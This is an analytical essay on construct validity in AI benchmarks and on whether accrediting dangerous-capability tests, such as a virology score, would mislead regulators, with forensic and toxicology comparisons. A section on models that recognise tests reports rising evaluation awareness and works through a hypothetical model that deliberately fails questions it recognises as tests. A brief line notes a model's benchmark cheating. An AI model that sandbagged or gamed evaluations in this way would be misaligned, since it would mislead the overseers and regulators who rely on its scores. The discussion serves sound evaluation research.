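Researchers test a network mainly with two kinds of evidence. *Convergent evidence* is agreement between tests of the same construct. *Discriminant evidence* is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. An anxiety questionnaire needs both, because if its scores correlated as strongly with vocabulary scores as with scores on other anxiety questionnaires, psychologists would suspect that it measured reading ability.

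Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and checked whether the benchmarks in a group rank the models in a similar order. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four that were sensitive to answer format, leaving 48.

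The capability benchmarks converged but mostly failed to discriminate. Rankings on different knowledge tests agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with rankings on reasoning tests. If evaluators cannot separate knowledge from reasoning in this way, they should not expect to separate skill at virology troubleshooting from skill at science exams. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not remove the influence of general ability, and Kearns's results suggest that this influence may be large.

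BBQ is a set of questions about social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in the reports that accompany new commercial models. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A better BBQ score may therefore partly reflect better reasoning.

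The method can also confirm that two tests measure different things. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, as their designers had expected.

One of the two ways a test can fail to match its construct is *construct under-representation*, which means that it leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles large numbers. The text-only virology score has a similar gap because it excludes every question that needs an image, and recognising a failed experiment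 from a photograph is presumably part of troubleshooting. Even the full set of questions leaves out all hands-on work.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. The format of the answers is a common source. Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by an AI model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

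That result should worry two evaluators who write independent virology tests but both use a language model to grade the answers. If their results agree closely, they might take this for convergent evidence when much of the agreement came from the grading. The traditional remedy, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described in 1959, is to measure several constructs, each by several methods. In the virology case, the evaluator could test both troubleshooting and some unrelated skill by multiple choice, by written answers that experts mark, and by tasks the model carries out. This takes more work than a single question set, but Desai and colleagues have published their scores, so the developer of a new benchmark can make comparisons by running only a subset of the same models.

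Model rankings on safety benchmarks presented as measuring the same concept often agreed weakly or not at all, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are bad, because safety concepts can depend on the task, user, environment and normative standard, and where they do, we should not expect a single ranking of models.

### A trait of the model or a difference it makes

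Most of the evidence described so far treats a capability as a trait, something the model has whether or not anyone uses it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluator who reports a score already assumes some theory of this kind, usually without stating it. The simplest is classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. They think that it describes AI models badly, because a model's errors shift systematically with wording, settings and context. For a single question they suggest something closer to

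observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

An evaluator can estimate some of these effects by varying the wording and settings, and so get closer to the true score. The true score is still a property of the model, however complicated the equation becomes.

Uplift does not depend on the model alone, because it is the difference between the rate at which people succeed with the model's help and the rate at which they succeed unaided. Anything that changes what people can do unaided changes the uplift, even if the model stays the same. In the invented trials below, the model and its score of 62% on the virology test are the same throughout.

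| Participants | Tools available to both groups | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Textbooks | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 12.5 |
| Beginners | Web search | 2 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 10 |
| Beginners | Web search and last year's AI model | 5 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 5 |
| Doctoral students in virology | Web search | 30 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 2.5 |

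The model has no single real uplift, so which of these figures matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release the model could reasonably argue that beginners already have last year's model, so the relevant figure is 5 points. But if every new model adds 5 points to the one before, after four releases beginners succeed 20 points more often without any single comparison having looked alarming. A government worried about the total would compare the model with web search alone, or with whatever people had before the first of these models came out.

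Uplift can also be negative, for example if beginners trust a confident wrong answer when they would otherwise have looked the answer up. A true score on the virology test cannot be negative, which is another sign that the two are different kinds of quantity.

To establish uplift, an experimenter has to compare people who have the model with similar people who do not, ideally by assigning them at random. A network of correlations between benchmarks cannot replace this comparison, because every benchmark could be an excellent measure of the model's knowledge even if no one had watched a beginner try to use the model. On the causal account, the virology test could not be a valid measure of uplift, because uplift is not an attribute of the model that could cause its scores to vary.

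The virology score might still be useful, as the block test is to the employer. If researchers ran trials with, say, ten models and found that those with higher scores gave beginners more uplift, a regulator could use the score to predict uplift without running a trial for every model. Cronbach and Meehl would call this predictive validity, and it requires no theory of what the score measures. But researchers would have to run the ten trials first, and perhaps new ones whenever the models or the beginners' other tools change much.

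This kind of prediction fails when the regulator wants to know about people whom nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl noted the same problem for counsellors, who must forecast how a client will behave in situations for which no correlation exists, and so rely on a general concept such as anxiety. A regulator concerned about would-be attackers with a dangerous organism also has this problem, because no researcher will run that trial.

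An evaluator can partly correct for differences between the volunteers in a trial and likely attackers by reweighting the results. Suppose half the volunteers have some laboratory training. The uplift is 4 points among them and 16 points among the rest, so the average is 10. If the regulator believes that nine in ten potential attackers have no training, the estimated average uplift for potential attackers is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4, or 14.8 points. This estimate assumes that training is the only relevant difference between the volunteers and the attackers. Attackers may also be more determined, have more money, work in teams, or keep going for a year when the trial lasted eight weeks. Some of these differences would raise the uplift and others would lower it. For example, the uplift would be lower for a well-funded team that might have managed without the model. An evaluator can test the effects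 of a few of these differences in further trials, but has to justify any assumptions about the rest by argument.

### How benchmark developers justify their claims

Few developers make this argument. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, selected from more than 46,000 papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, how it did so, and what evidence its developers offered.

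| What the reviewers recorded | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Developers define what they want to measure | 78.2% |
| Developers offer some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Developers compare results with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Developers compare results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Developers compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
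| Developers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions that developers gave to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. The 53.4% figure is less encouraging than it looks because the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as developers suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16% of developers attempted what a testing laboratory would consider basic, and 31.2% made the kind of comparison most relevant to the regulator's problem.

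The judgements behind these percentages were not always clear-cut. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Companies run many dangerous capability tests themselves, so the percentages may not hold for those tests, which could do better or worse.

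METR's time horizon estimates assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models without that assumption. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

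Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions for anyone who wants to express AI ability on a human scale:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work people care about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability describe the results well?
3. Does the human measure, here time, mean the same thing across tasks, and have researchers measured it properly?
4. Does the human measure predict which tasks the models solve?
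5. Does an equal step on the scale mean an equal improvement everywhere?

They examine only the last two and assume that the answers to the others are yes. On METR's tasks, human time predicts success well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so the steps are unequal. Much depends on those assumptions. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings from engineers and used an expert's estimate instead, which bears on the third question. The data also predate METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating.

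They also calculated each model's general ability across all the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The published numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability at METR's software tasks but a less good measure of how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can handle. Both interpretations fit the same scores, so a second laboratory could reproduce every one of METR's numbers without learning which is correct.

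## The argument that accreditation would give false assurance

Suppose the virology evaluator earned accreditation, and its 62% score reached the regulator with an accreditation body's mark on the cover. The regulator would know no more about weapons than before but might well trust the score more. That possibility is the basis of an argument against accrediting dangerous capability tests, which has four premises:

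1. Method validation shows how well a procedure performs against a stated quantity.
2. In a dangerous capability test, that quantity is a proxy for what the decision is about.
3. The checks that accreditation involves, such as repeat runs, comparisons between laboratories and proficiency tests, would not reveal a weak link between the proxy and the construct.
4. People who read the certificate will take it to cover that link.

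If all four hold, accreditation would make people more confident in a judgement about danger without giving them better grounds for it. If only the last one fails, the harm disappears, because readers would trust the 62% only as the share of right answers.

### The quantity the laboratory chooses

Even people who defend accreditation describe validation much as the first premise does. In *Scientific Excellence in the Forensic Science Community*, Isenberg and Oien (2017), both of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) Laboratory, explain that validation experiments test whether a method gives correct results when the experimenters already know the right answer. An AI evaluator who knows that 66 of a set of prepared answers are right can meet this condition for a score by running the scoring software on them, but cannot meet it for the regulator's question, because nobody has a model whose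 effect on would-be attackers is already known.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a written statement of what a method is fit for, but the laboratory writes that statement itself. In a statement defending forensic laboratories, the US Department of Justice stresses that the standard lets each laboratory choose the requirements, the experimental design and the extent of the validation. The department presents this as a strength, but it means that an evaluator who declares a modest use for a dangerous capability test, such as comparing successive versions of a model, needs only modest evidence.

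An evaluator who claimed that its test predicts uplift would have to give the assessor evidence for that claim, and the first premise would then be too narrow. But few organisations would choose to be assessed on this harder claim if an easier one earned the same accreditation mark. The premise therefore describes what evaluators are likely to do better than it describes what the standard allows.

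The second premise is hard to dispute, though some proxies are much closer to the real thing than others. A model that breaks into a practice computer performs some of the steps of a real attack, while one that answers a written question about a failed cell culture performs none of the steps of growing a virus. But even a distant proxy can be useful. Doctors can use the proxies that clinical laboratories report, and safety inspectors can use asbestos counts, because other researchers have established what the numbers mean for health. The argument applies only where nobody has done the equivalent work, and almost nobody has done it for the virology score.

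### Errors that survive every comparison

The claim that accreditation checks would miss a weak link is partly a matter of algebra. Suppose a reader wants to know what share of unfamiliar troubleshooting questions the model could answer. The result from any one laboratory is roughly

result = true share + shared error + that laboratory's own error + chance error in the run

Repeating the run averages out the chance error. Subtracting one laboratory's result from another's cancels both the true share and the error common to the two laboratories, leaving the difference between their own errors, plus some chance error. The laboratories therefore learn nothing about the true share or their common error by comparing results.

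For example, suppose the model's true share is 48%, but it scores 62% because it saw some of the questions during training. Ten laboratories run the test, and their results scatter around 62% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of their average is 3/√10, or 0.95 points, so together they would report 62%, plus or minus about 2. A hundred laboratories would report 62%, plus or minus 0.6. Adding laboratories narrows the interval, but its center stays 14 points above the true share.

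Real cases are sometimes cruder. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one of them. Any laboratory could have reproduced that score exactly, even though it reflected no ability to do the tasks.

A chemist would probably have caught it, though. Chemists routinely run a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance they are looking for, and an agent that does nothing is a blank. If the method finds 38% of something in a blank, the method is wrong, and a single laboratory can see that. So the premise is too sweeping if it means that laboratory practice never exposes a shared error. Checking a method against something with a known answer can expose shared errors that comparisons between laboratories cannot.

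The table shows which of the usual checks would find each of six faults in the virology test. In the proficiency test (fourth column), an organiser sends every laboratory the same prepared answers to score.

| Fault | Repeat runs | Comparison between laboratories | Proficiency test on prepared answers | Another way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores vary from run to run | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
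| One laboratory uses the wrong prompt | No | Yes | No | Inspect its records |
| Scoring software rejects some right answers | No | Only if others use different software | Yes | Mark a sample by hand |
| The answer key contains mistakes | No | No | Only if the organiser has a better key | Ask virologists to review it |
| The model memorised the questions | No | No | No | Write new questions |
| The model's answers do not help beginners | No | No | No | Run a trial with beginners |

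An organiser could improve on the fifth row by training a small model on the test's own answers, sending it to every laboratory, and seeing which of them noticed. This would be fairly cheap, and it would let accreditation detect memorisation. The same method wouldn't work for the last row, because the organiser would need a model whose uplift it already knew, and it could know that only from a trial with people.

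Caban describes a similar problem in tests where one AI model plays a human user. In an experiment he cites, an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. He argues that even if judges agreed perfectly on how to score the resulting conversations, the artificial customer could still distort the scores.

He turns this into a formula in which the validity of a whole test is at most the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, for the choice of tasks, the realism of the simulation and the quality of the judging:

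V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(judging)

With values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the formula gives a limit of 0.42. Perfect agreement among judges would raise the last value to 1, but the limit only to 0.56. The formula helps illustrate where laboratory comparisons stop being useful, but it should not be used in an uncertainty budget. Caban calls it a heuristic, not a theorem, and he could not obtain the judging value for any of the five benchmark configurations he applied it to. The three values are also different kinds of statistic, so it is unclear what their product measures.

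### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently because it notices it is being tested, every laboratory's results will share the same error. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. These figures come from a single run and count only awareness that the model put into words. A model may also notice a test without changing its answer.

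Suppose a model could answer 62% of the virology questions but, as an extreme case, deliberately fails every question it recognises as part of a test. It would score 60.8% if it recognised 2% of them and 49.2% if it recognised 20.6%. Every laboratory that ran the same questions in the same way would record the same fall, and a reader could easily take the lower score as a sign that the model is safer, even though its ability has not changed.

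Laboratories can partly defend against this by varying the wording and setting of a test to see whether the results change. But tests of dangerous capabilities are hard to disguise. An arithmetic question can look like an ordinary user's homework, while a request for help with a dangerous pathogen is conspicuous in any setting.

### The forensic precedent

Forensic scientists have had this dispute, with courts in the place of regulators. In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, found that lawyers were introducing much forensic evidence at American trials without any meaningful scientific validation. It also warned that an accredited laboratory can still make mistakes. In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do.

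PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) concerns methods in which an examiner compares, say, a bullet or fingerprint from a crime scene with one from a suspect to decide whether they have the same source. It distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended application. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner used the method reliably in the case at hand.

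For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST accepted only black-box studies as proof of validity. In these studies, researchers who know which pairs of samples truly match give many pairs to many examiners and count the wrong answers. PCAST also wanted samples as poor as those in real cases, a design fixed in advance, organisers with no stake in the outcome, open data, and more than one study by separate groups.

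PCAST wrote that certification and accreditation programmes, standard protocols, proficiency tests and codes of ethics "cannot substitute for actual evidence of scientific validity and reliability". It added in a footnote that pseudoscientific disciplines have such practices too. It also did not accept long experience as proof, because forensic examiners seldom find out whether their answers in real cases were right.

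PCAST then assessed seven methods. A false positive, in the table, is a declared match between samples from different sources.

| Method | PCAST's conclusion in 2016 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid | Very low chance of a coincidental match |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid for some software, within a narrow range | Tests of three-person mixtures in which the smallest share was at least 20% |
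| Fingerprints | Valid | False positives could be as frequent as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another |
| Bullets and cartridge cases matched to a gun | Falls short | One sound study, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 66 and possibly 1 in 46 |
| Shoeprints matched to a particular shoe | Not valid | No suitable studies |
| Hairs compared under a microscope | Not established | DNA tests contradicted 9 of 80 matches |
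| Bitemarks | Far from valid | False-positive rates typically above 10% |

Bitemark analysis is the most notorious example, but it is weak evidence about accreditation because forensic laboratories don't necessarily offer it. The Department of Justice says its own laboratories do not practise it.

Firearms comparison is a better test of the false assurance argument. Many earlier studies reported almost no errors, but in several of them the gun that fired each bullet was always among the options. Examiners could succeed by picking the closest match and never had to conclude that none of the guns matched. PCAST calculated that studies of this design had understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold. In one of them, 507 participants from twenty countries did very well and agreed with one another, but their task was easier than the one examiners face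 in a criminal case.

Isenberg and Oien defend these studies by pointing out that the researchers used guns manufactured one after another, whose marks are especially hard to tell apart, and that the examiners still answered correctly. Using such guns makes the comparisons harder, but the studies still lack cases in which the right answer is "none of these".

Isenberg and Oien also write that accredited crime laboratories have to show that each discipline they practise is accurate, reliable and suited to its purpose, and that 88% of the 409 publicly funded crime laboratories in the United States were accredited. If the requirement is as they describe, assessors accepted evidence for firearms comparison in which PCAST, looking for measured error rates, found only one sound study. This is the precedent's strongest support for the premise that accreditation can miss a weak link. Isenberg and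 Oien themselves say that method validation cannot produce an error rate for a whole discipline or an individual examiner.

Part of the precedent counts against this argument. In a murder case in upstate New York, two programs for analysing DNA mixtures disagreed about whether a sample contained a trace, about 1%, of the defendant's DNA. The judge excluded the evidence because nobody had tested the method enough. Comparing two methods did reveal a problem there, and a second, quite different virology test might reveal problems with the first. Agreement between the two tests would be only weak evidence that both were right.

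### The replies to PCAST

The FBI published comments on the PCAST report the day the report came out. It agreed that forensic science needed more research, but objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria, had not said how many studies would be enough, and had left out numerous published studies that seemed to meet those criteria. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), writing to the President on behalf of 2,500 elected and appointed prosecutors, disputed the report's logic. The Department of Justice also lists among the criticisms a statement that the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors issued ten days after the report.

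PCAST responded by inviting people to send the missing studies. According to its January addendum (PCAST, 2017), 26 parties replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. The Department of Justice told PCAST in late December that it had no further studies to offer. Many respondents maintained that validity did not depend on testing examiners, but none proposed another way to establish it. PCAST repeated that good professional practices are critical in any discipline but can never establish validity on their own.

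Kaminar raises a different objection on the website of the Texas District and County Attorneys Association. Error-rate studies test individual examiners, whereas accredited laboratories have procedures designed to catch an individual's mistakes. This is a fair point, but a second check catches careless mistakes better than mistakes caused by a weakness in the method. Suppose one examiner in 66 wrongly declares a match, and a colleague who checks the work notices nine in ten of these errors. The laboratory's error rate falls to 1 in 660. But if the first examiner erred because two guns really do leave very similar marks, the colleague will see the same marks and will probably make the same error.

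The Department of Justice later published a fuller rebuttal, which cites court decisions from as late as 2020. It argues that comparing patterns is not measurement. The international vocabulary of metrology applies "measurement" only to quantities with a size, not to properties such as the colour of a paint sample, whereas examiners report categories such as "source identification". The department accepts that each of PCAST's criteria is uncontroversial on its own, but denies that a method must satisfy all of them. It cites Food and Drug Administration guidance that allows several study designs for medical devices.

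The point about study designs is reasonable, and it helps AI evaluators, who will seldom meet all six criteria. The point about vocabulary matters less, because a category can be wrong just as a number can, and PCAST had asked only for a count of how often it is wrong. An AI evaluator could not make the vocabulary argument about a score, which is a quantity, but might make it about a verdict such as "below the danger threshold".

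By early 2017, after the report, West Virginia University was running a first study of shoeprint examiners, and the FBI Laboratory, which had already tested fingerprint examiners, had begun similar studies in three other disciplines. This research is perhaps the most useful part of the precedent for AI. Fingerprint examiners had claimed for decades that their method was infallible, and accreditation did not correct them. They learned their error rate when outside critics demanded it and the FBI paid for the experiment.

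AI evaluators cannot copy that experiment directly, because a researcher who fires a gun knows which gun the bullet came from, but no one can observe how much a model would help a terrorist. The nearest equivalent is a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless task. PCAST's principle that a study's test problems limit what it can establish would confine the conclusion to tasks of that kind.

The standard of proof also depends on how the evidence is used. PCAST set its criteria for evidence that helps to convict people, and noted that detectives may use more exploratory methods. A regulator deciding whether to investigate a model further is acting more like a detective, and could sensibly treat 62% as a lead. A company that cites a low score as proof that its model is safe to release should expect questions closer to those a court would ask.

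PCAST's remarks on proficiency tests apply to AI with fewer adjustments. People perform differently when they know they are being tested, so PCAST wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework, as American airport security staff are tested with weapons hidden in luggage. It did not think laboratories could do this everywhere yet. It also quoted the head of the leading American proficiency testing company, who had said publicly that "Easy tests are favored by the community." Anyone who designs a proficiency scheme for AI evaluators, most of whom depend on developers for access to models, should expect similar pressure to make the tests easy.

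### How readers understand the mark

The claim that readers would misunderstand an accredited dangerous capability test is a prediction based on evidence from other fields. There is no direct evidence for it because there are no criteria for accrediting the organisations that would run such a test, so no regulator has had a certificate to misread.

Hair comparison is the most disturbing example. An examiner could accurately report that two hairs looked alike under the microscope, but jurors wanted to know whose hair it was. Isenberg and Oien say people misread the 9 matches in 80 that DNA contradicted as an error rate of 11%. Hairs from two people can share the same features by chance, so the examiners may have made no mistake about what they saw. A review by the Department of Justice and the FBI found that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases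 in which prosecutors had used hair comparison testimony against a defendant at trial. So the laboratory's own staff, as well as its audience, had stretched an accurate observation into a claim about identity. The review did not, however, examine what jurors made of accreditation.

Some of the misunderstanding would come from how people promote accreditation. Isenberg and Oien write that accreditation assures the public that a laboratory's results can be relied upon, so a reader could reasonably rely on them. One objection to PCAST held that accrediting bodies help to guarantee that experts testify to "solid forensic facts". The blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016) replied that accreditation is not designed to examine the premises of a field. If people who work with forensic evidence need that reminder, a busy official reading about an AI model may need it more.

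Defenders of accreditation usually reply that its scope is explicit, and the virology evaluator's schedule would not mention weapons. This protects anyone who reads the schedule, but most people would presumably see only the words "independently tested by an accredited laboratory" in a system card or news report.

Experience with self-driving cars suggests that a clear disclaimer doesn't always help. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* how California required companies testing these cars to report mileage and disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports describe individual companies' activity and are not direct comparisons between them. Lin and colleagues nevertheless find that safety claims increasingly rely on such records.

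Comparing disengagement counts can mislead even when the counts are exact. Suppose company A reports 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and company B reports 40 in the same distance through a city centre. Company A looks four times as good, but the difference may be due entirely to the roads. Federal crash reports have further weaknesses, since they don't include mileage and several may describe the same crash. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver supported a stronger claim because it compared crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. The researchers could do this because Waymo had the mileage, and Lin and colleagues point out that the people with the best data are often the least independent. AI developers are in the same position, since they know how people use their models and outside evaluators mostly do not.

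Lin and colleagues offer an argument but no new data, and they don't estimate how many readers draw the wrong conclusion. Their argument better supports the claim that misreading can happen than the claim that it is common.

Some people who rely on accreditation also learn what it doesn't show. The Department of Justice lists ten federal and state decisions that cited PCAST's report in support of limits on firearms testimony. Those judges presumably knew that crime laboratories were accredited, and looked past it once a credible body had explained what was missing. Other courts went on admitting the testimony, and even this mixed record required a report from a presidential council.

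An inexpensive experiment could test whether accreditation gives false assurance. Researchers could show two hundred officials the same virology result, half with an accreditation mark and half without, and ask each how likely the model is to help a beginner produce a virus. If the officials who saw the mark gave a higher figure, it would have affected a judgement it should not affect. A third group could see the mark with a sentence about its limits, which would show whether that warning prevents the effect.

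### The errors accreditation would remove

This argument leaves much of the case for accreditation intact, because AI evaluators often omit checks that a testing laboratory would consider basic. In a survey of 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, Caban found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most results are the same. Suppose an agent fails 90% of its tasks, and two graders each mark a random 90% as failures. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the tasks without looking at any. If they actually agree on 85%, the corrected figure is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A paper that reported only the 85% would make its grading seem much more reliable than it was.

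In one experiment that Caban cites, a simple text-matching program scored 0.049 against human graders, barely better than chance. A single language model scored 0.567, and the two humans scored 0.835 against each other. An assessor who asked for evidence that the grading worked would have rejected the text-matching program at the first visit.

Caban chose the papers he coded to illustrate different failures, so 47% is not an estimate for the whole field. He also checked his coding with three language models, which could share errors with one another, a problem his paper warns about. Shared errors are not much of a concern for the 47%, because a coder only has to find whether a statistic appears in the paper, and the four sets of codes agreed closely (0.834). They are more of a concern for his broader claim that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, reported the measure incompletely,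 or had none. The four coders' figures for that claim ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

These failures weaken the false assurance argument in one respect. The argument's baseline is a reader who is sceptical of unaccredited scores, but people already act on those scores. If the regulator would have trusted the 62% anyway, accreditation adds little false confidence, and the assessor's visit may remove a good deal of error.

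How much assurance accreditation gives depends on which errors are largest. When an examiner matches DNA from a single person, the chance of a coincidental match is tiny, and scientists can calculate it. PCAST notes that human and technical failures, such as swapped or contaminated samples, may be hundreds of times more common. The FBI requires laboratories that contribute to its national DNA index to run controls for contamination and test their analysts twice a year, and those rules address nearly all of the remaining risk. For the virology test, such failures are probably the smaller source of error. An assessor could find a wrong prompt or a faulty scoring program, either of which might shift the result by several points, but no one can yet estimate how far a correct score could mislead the regulator about beginners.

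## The argument that validation for an intended use can include construct evidence

People who favour accreditation can answer that validation, read broadly, includes showing that a test is fit for its intended use. On this view, a laboratory that claims its virology test can rule out uplift for novices has to support that claim with evidence in its validation file, where an assessor can examine it. Toxicologists, bodies that certify people and some clinical laboratories already have to supply such evidence, and on this view AI evaluators could too.

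The argument has three premises. First, the use a laboratory claims for a test determines what the laboratory has to prove. Second, other fields treat the link between a test and the outcome as part of validation. Third, evaluators can gather comparable evidence about dangerous capabilities. The third premise is the most doubtful.

### What a claim to rule out uplift commits a laboratory to

The premise about intended use follows almost directly from the definition of validation, but "ruling out" is a demanding use. Suppose the virology evaluator declares that any model scoring below 40% gives novices an uplift of less than ten percentage points. To check this, the evaluator needs to take models whose uplift researchers have already measured at ten points or more and count how many score below 40%.

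Even if ten such models all score above 40%, the test could still miss many dangerous models. A test that misses 26% of them would catch ten in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the test misses fewer than one in ten, the evaluator would need 29 dangerous models and no misses. It is hard to imagine an evaluator collecting that many.

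The easier option for a laboratory is to validate the test only as a measure of the share of correct answers and send the developer a score. The developer then writes in its system card that the score, together with other evidence, places the model below its danger threshold. Everything the laboratory reported is true, but nobody has validated the use of the score to judge whether the model is below the threshold.

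Laboratories in other fields also normally leave the last step to the customer. But a water company that receives a lead measurement compares it with a legal limit that other people set after studying the effects of lead. An AI developer decides for itself what the score means and compares it with its own threshold, while it has a product waiting to be released.

An assessor has some leverage because, under clause 7.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17025, a method's performance should be relevant to the customer's needs. If the developer ordered the test to help decide whether to release a model, the assessor could ask why the validation file doesn't address that decision. The evaluator could reply that the developer asked only for a score. Both positions are defensible, but an evaluator whose income depends on developers will probably prefer the narrower one.

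So the premise gives laboratories no reason to make the ambitious claim, but a regulator could. If a regulator accepted only tests that laboratories had validated for decisions about public access, an evaluator with a narrower validation could not sell its tests to developers who needed the regulator's approval. Who specifies the intended use also matters in other fields.

### Toxicology: reliability and relevance

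Regulators need to know which chemicals cause skin allergies, preferably without causing allergies in people. One method, the local lymph node assay, tests for this indirectly, in mice. A technician applies a chemical to their ears for three days, then measures how much the cells in the nearby lymph nodes are multiplying. If they multiply at least three times as much as in mice that received only the solvent, the chemical is classed as a sensitiser, a substance that can cause an allergy.

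The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes test guidelines that governments and companies use to judge chemical hazards. According to the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), validating a test means establishing both its reliability and its relevance "for a specific purpose". Reliability is the extent to which laboratories get the same results over time with the same protocol. Relevance concerns how the test relates to the effect in the species that regulators care about, and whether the test is useful for its purpose. If every laboratory got identical readings from a test on mouse lymph nodes, that would show that the test is reliable, but not that it is relevant.

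The guidance builds on eight principles that a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, agreed on. Anyone proposing a test must state its scientific need and regulatory purpose, explain how what it measures relates to the harm of interest, and show how it performs on reference chemicals. Preferably, the chemicals are in coded containers so that technicians cannot guess the right answer. The proposer must also compare the results with existing toxicity data and information from the species of concern, and open all the supporting data to review.

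The OECD's definition of a test method also includes the rationale or criteria for interpreting its results, so when toxicologists validate the mouse test, they also validate the threefold rule. The virology equivalent would be the rule that a score below 40% means an uplift below ten points. An evaluator following the OECD's definition could not leave that rule to the developer.

Toxicologists describe a test's predictive performance by its *sensitivity*, the share of harmful chemicals it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless chemicals it clears. In a hypothetical study of 50 reference chemicals, 30 cause allergies in people and 20 do not. The test flags 27 of the 30, a sensitivity of 90%, and clears 15 of the 20, a specificity of 75%. Overall, it classifies 42 of the 50 chemicals correctly, or 84%.

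How far a regulator can trust a negative result depends on those figures and on how common sensitisers are among the chemicals that companies submit. The table shows the same hypothetical test applied to two batches of 1,000 chemicals.

| | One chemical in ten is a sensitiser | Half are sensitisers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitisers in the batch | 100 | 500 |
| Sensitisers the test misses | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless chemicals the test clears | 675 | 375 |
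| Share of cleared chemicals that are sensitisers | 1.5% | 11.8% |

A chemical the test clears is about eight times as likely to be a sensitiser in the second batch, although the test has not changed. The OECD partly guards against this by asking for data on chemicals representative of those a regulatory programme handles. This would be harder for AI evaluators, because the share of new models that could help a novice presumably grows each year. A validation study on older models would then overstate how reassuring a low score is on a new one.

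The guidance is less strict about where the link to people comes from. Regulators can accept a new test based on its connection with effects in the species of concern or with an existing test. Many older tests predate formal validation criteria, and regulators accept them because of their long record. Some now serve as the standard for judging new tests.

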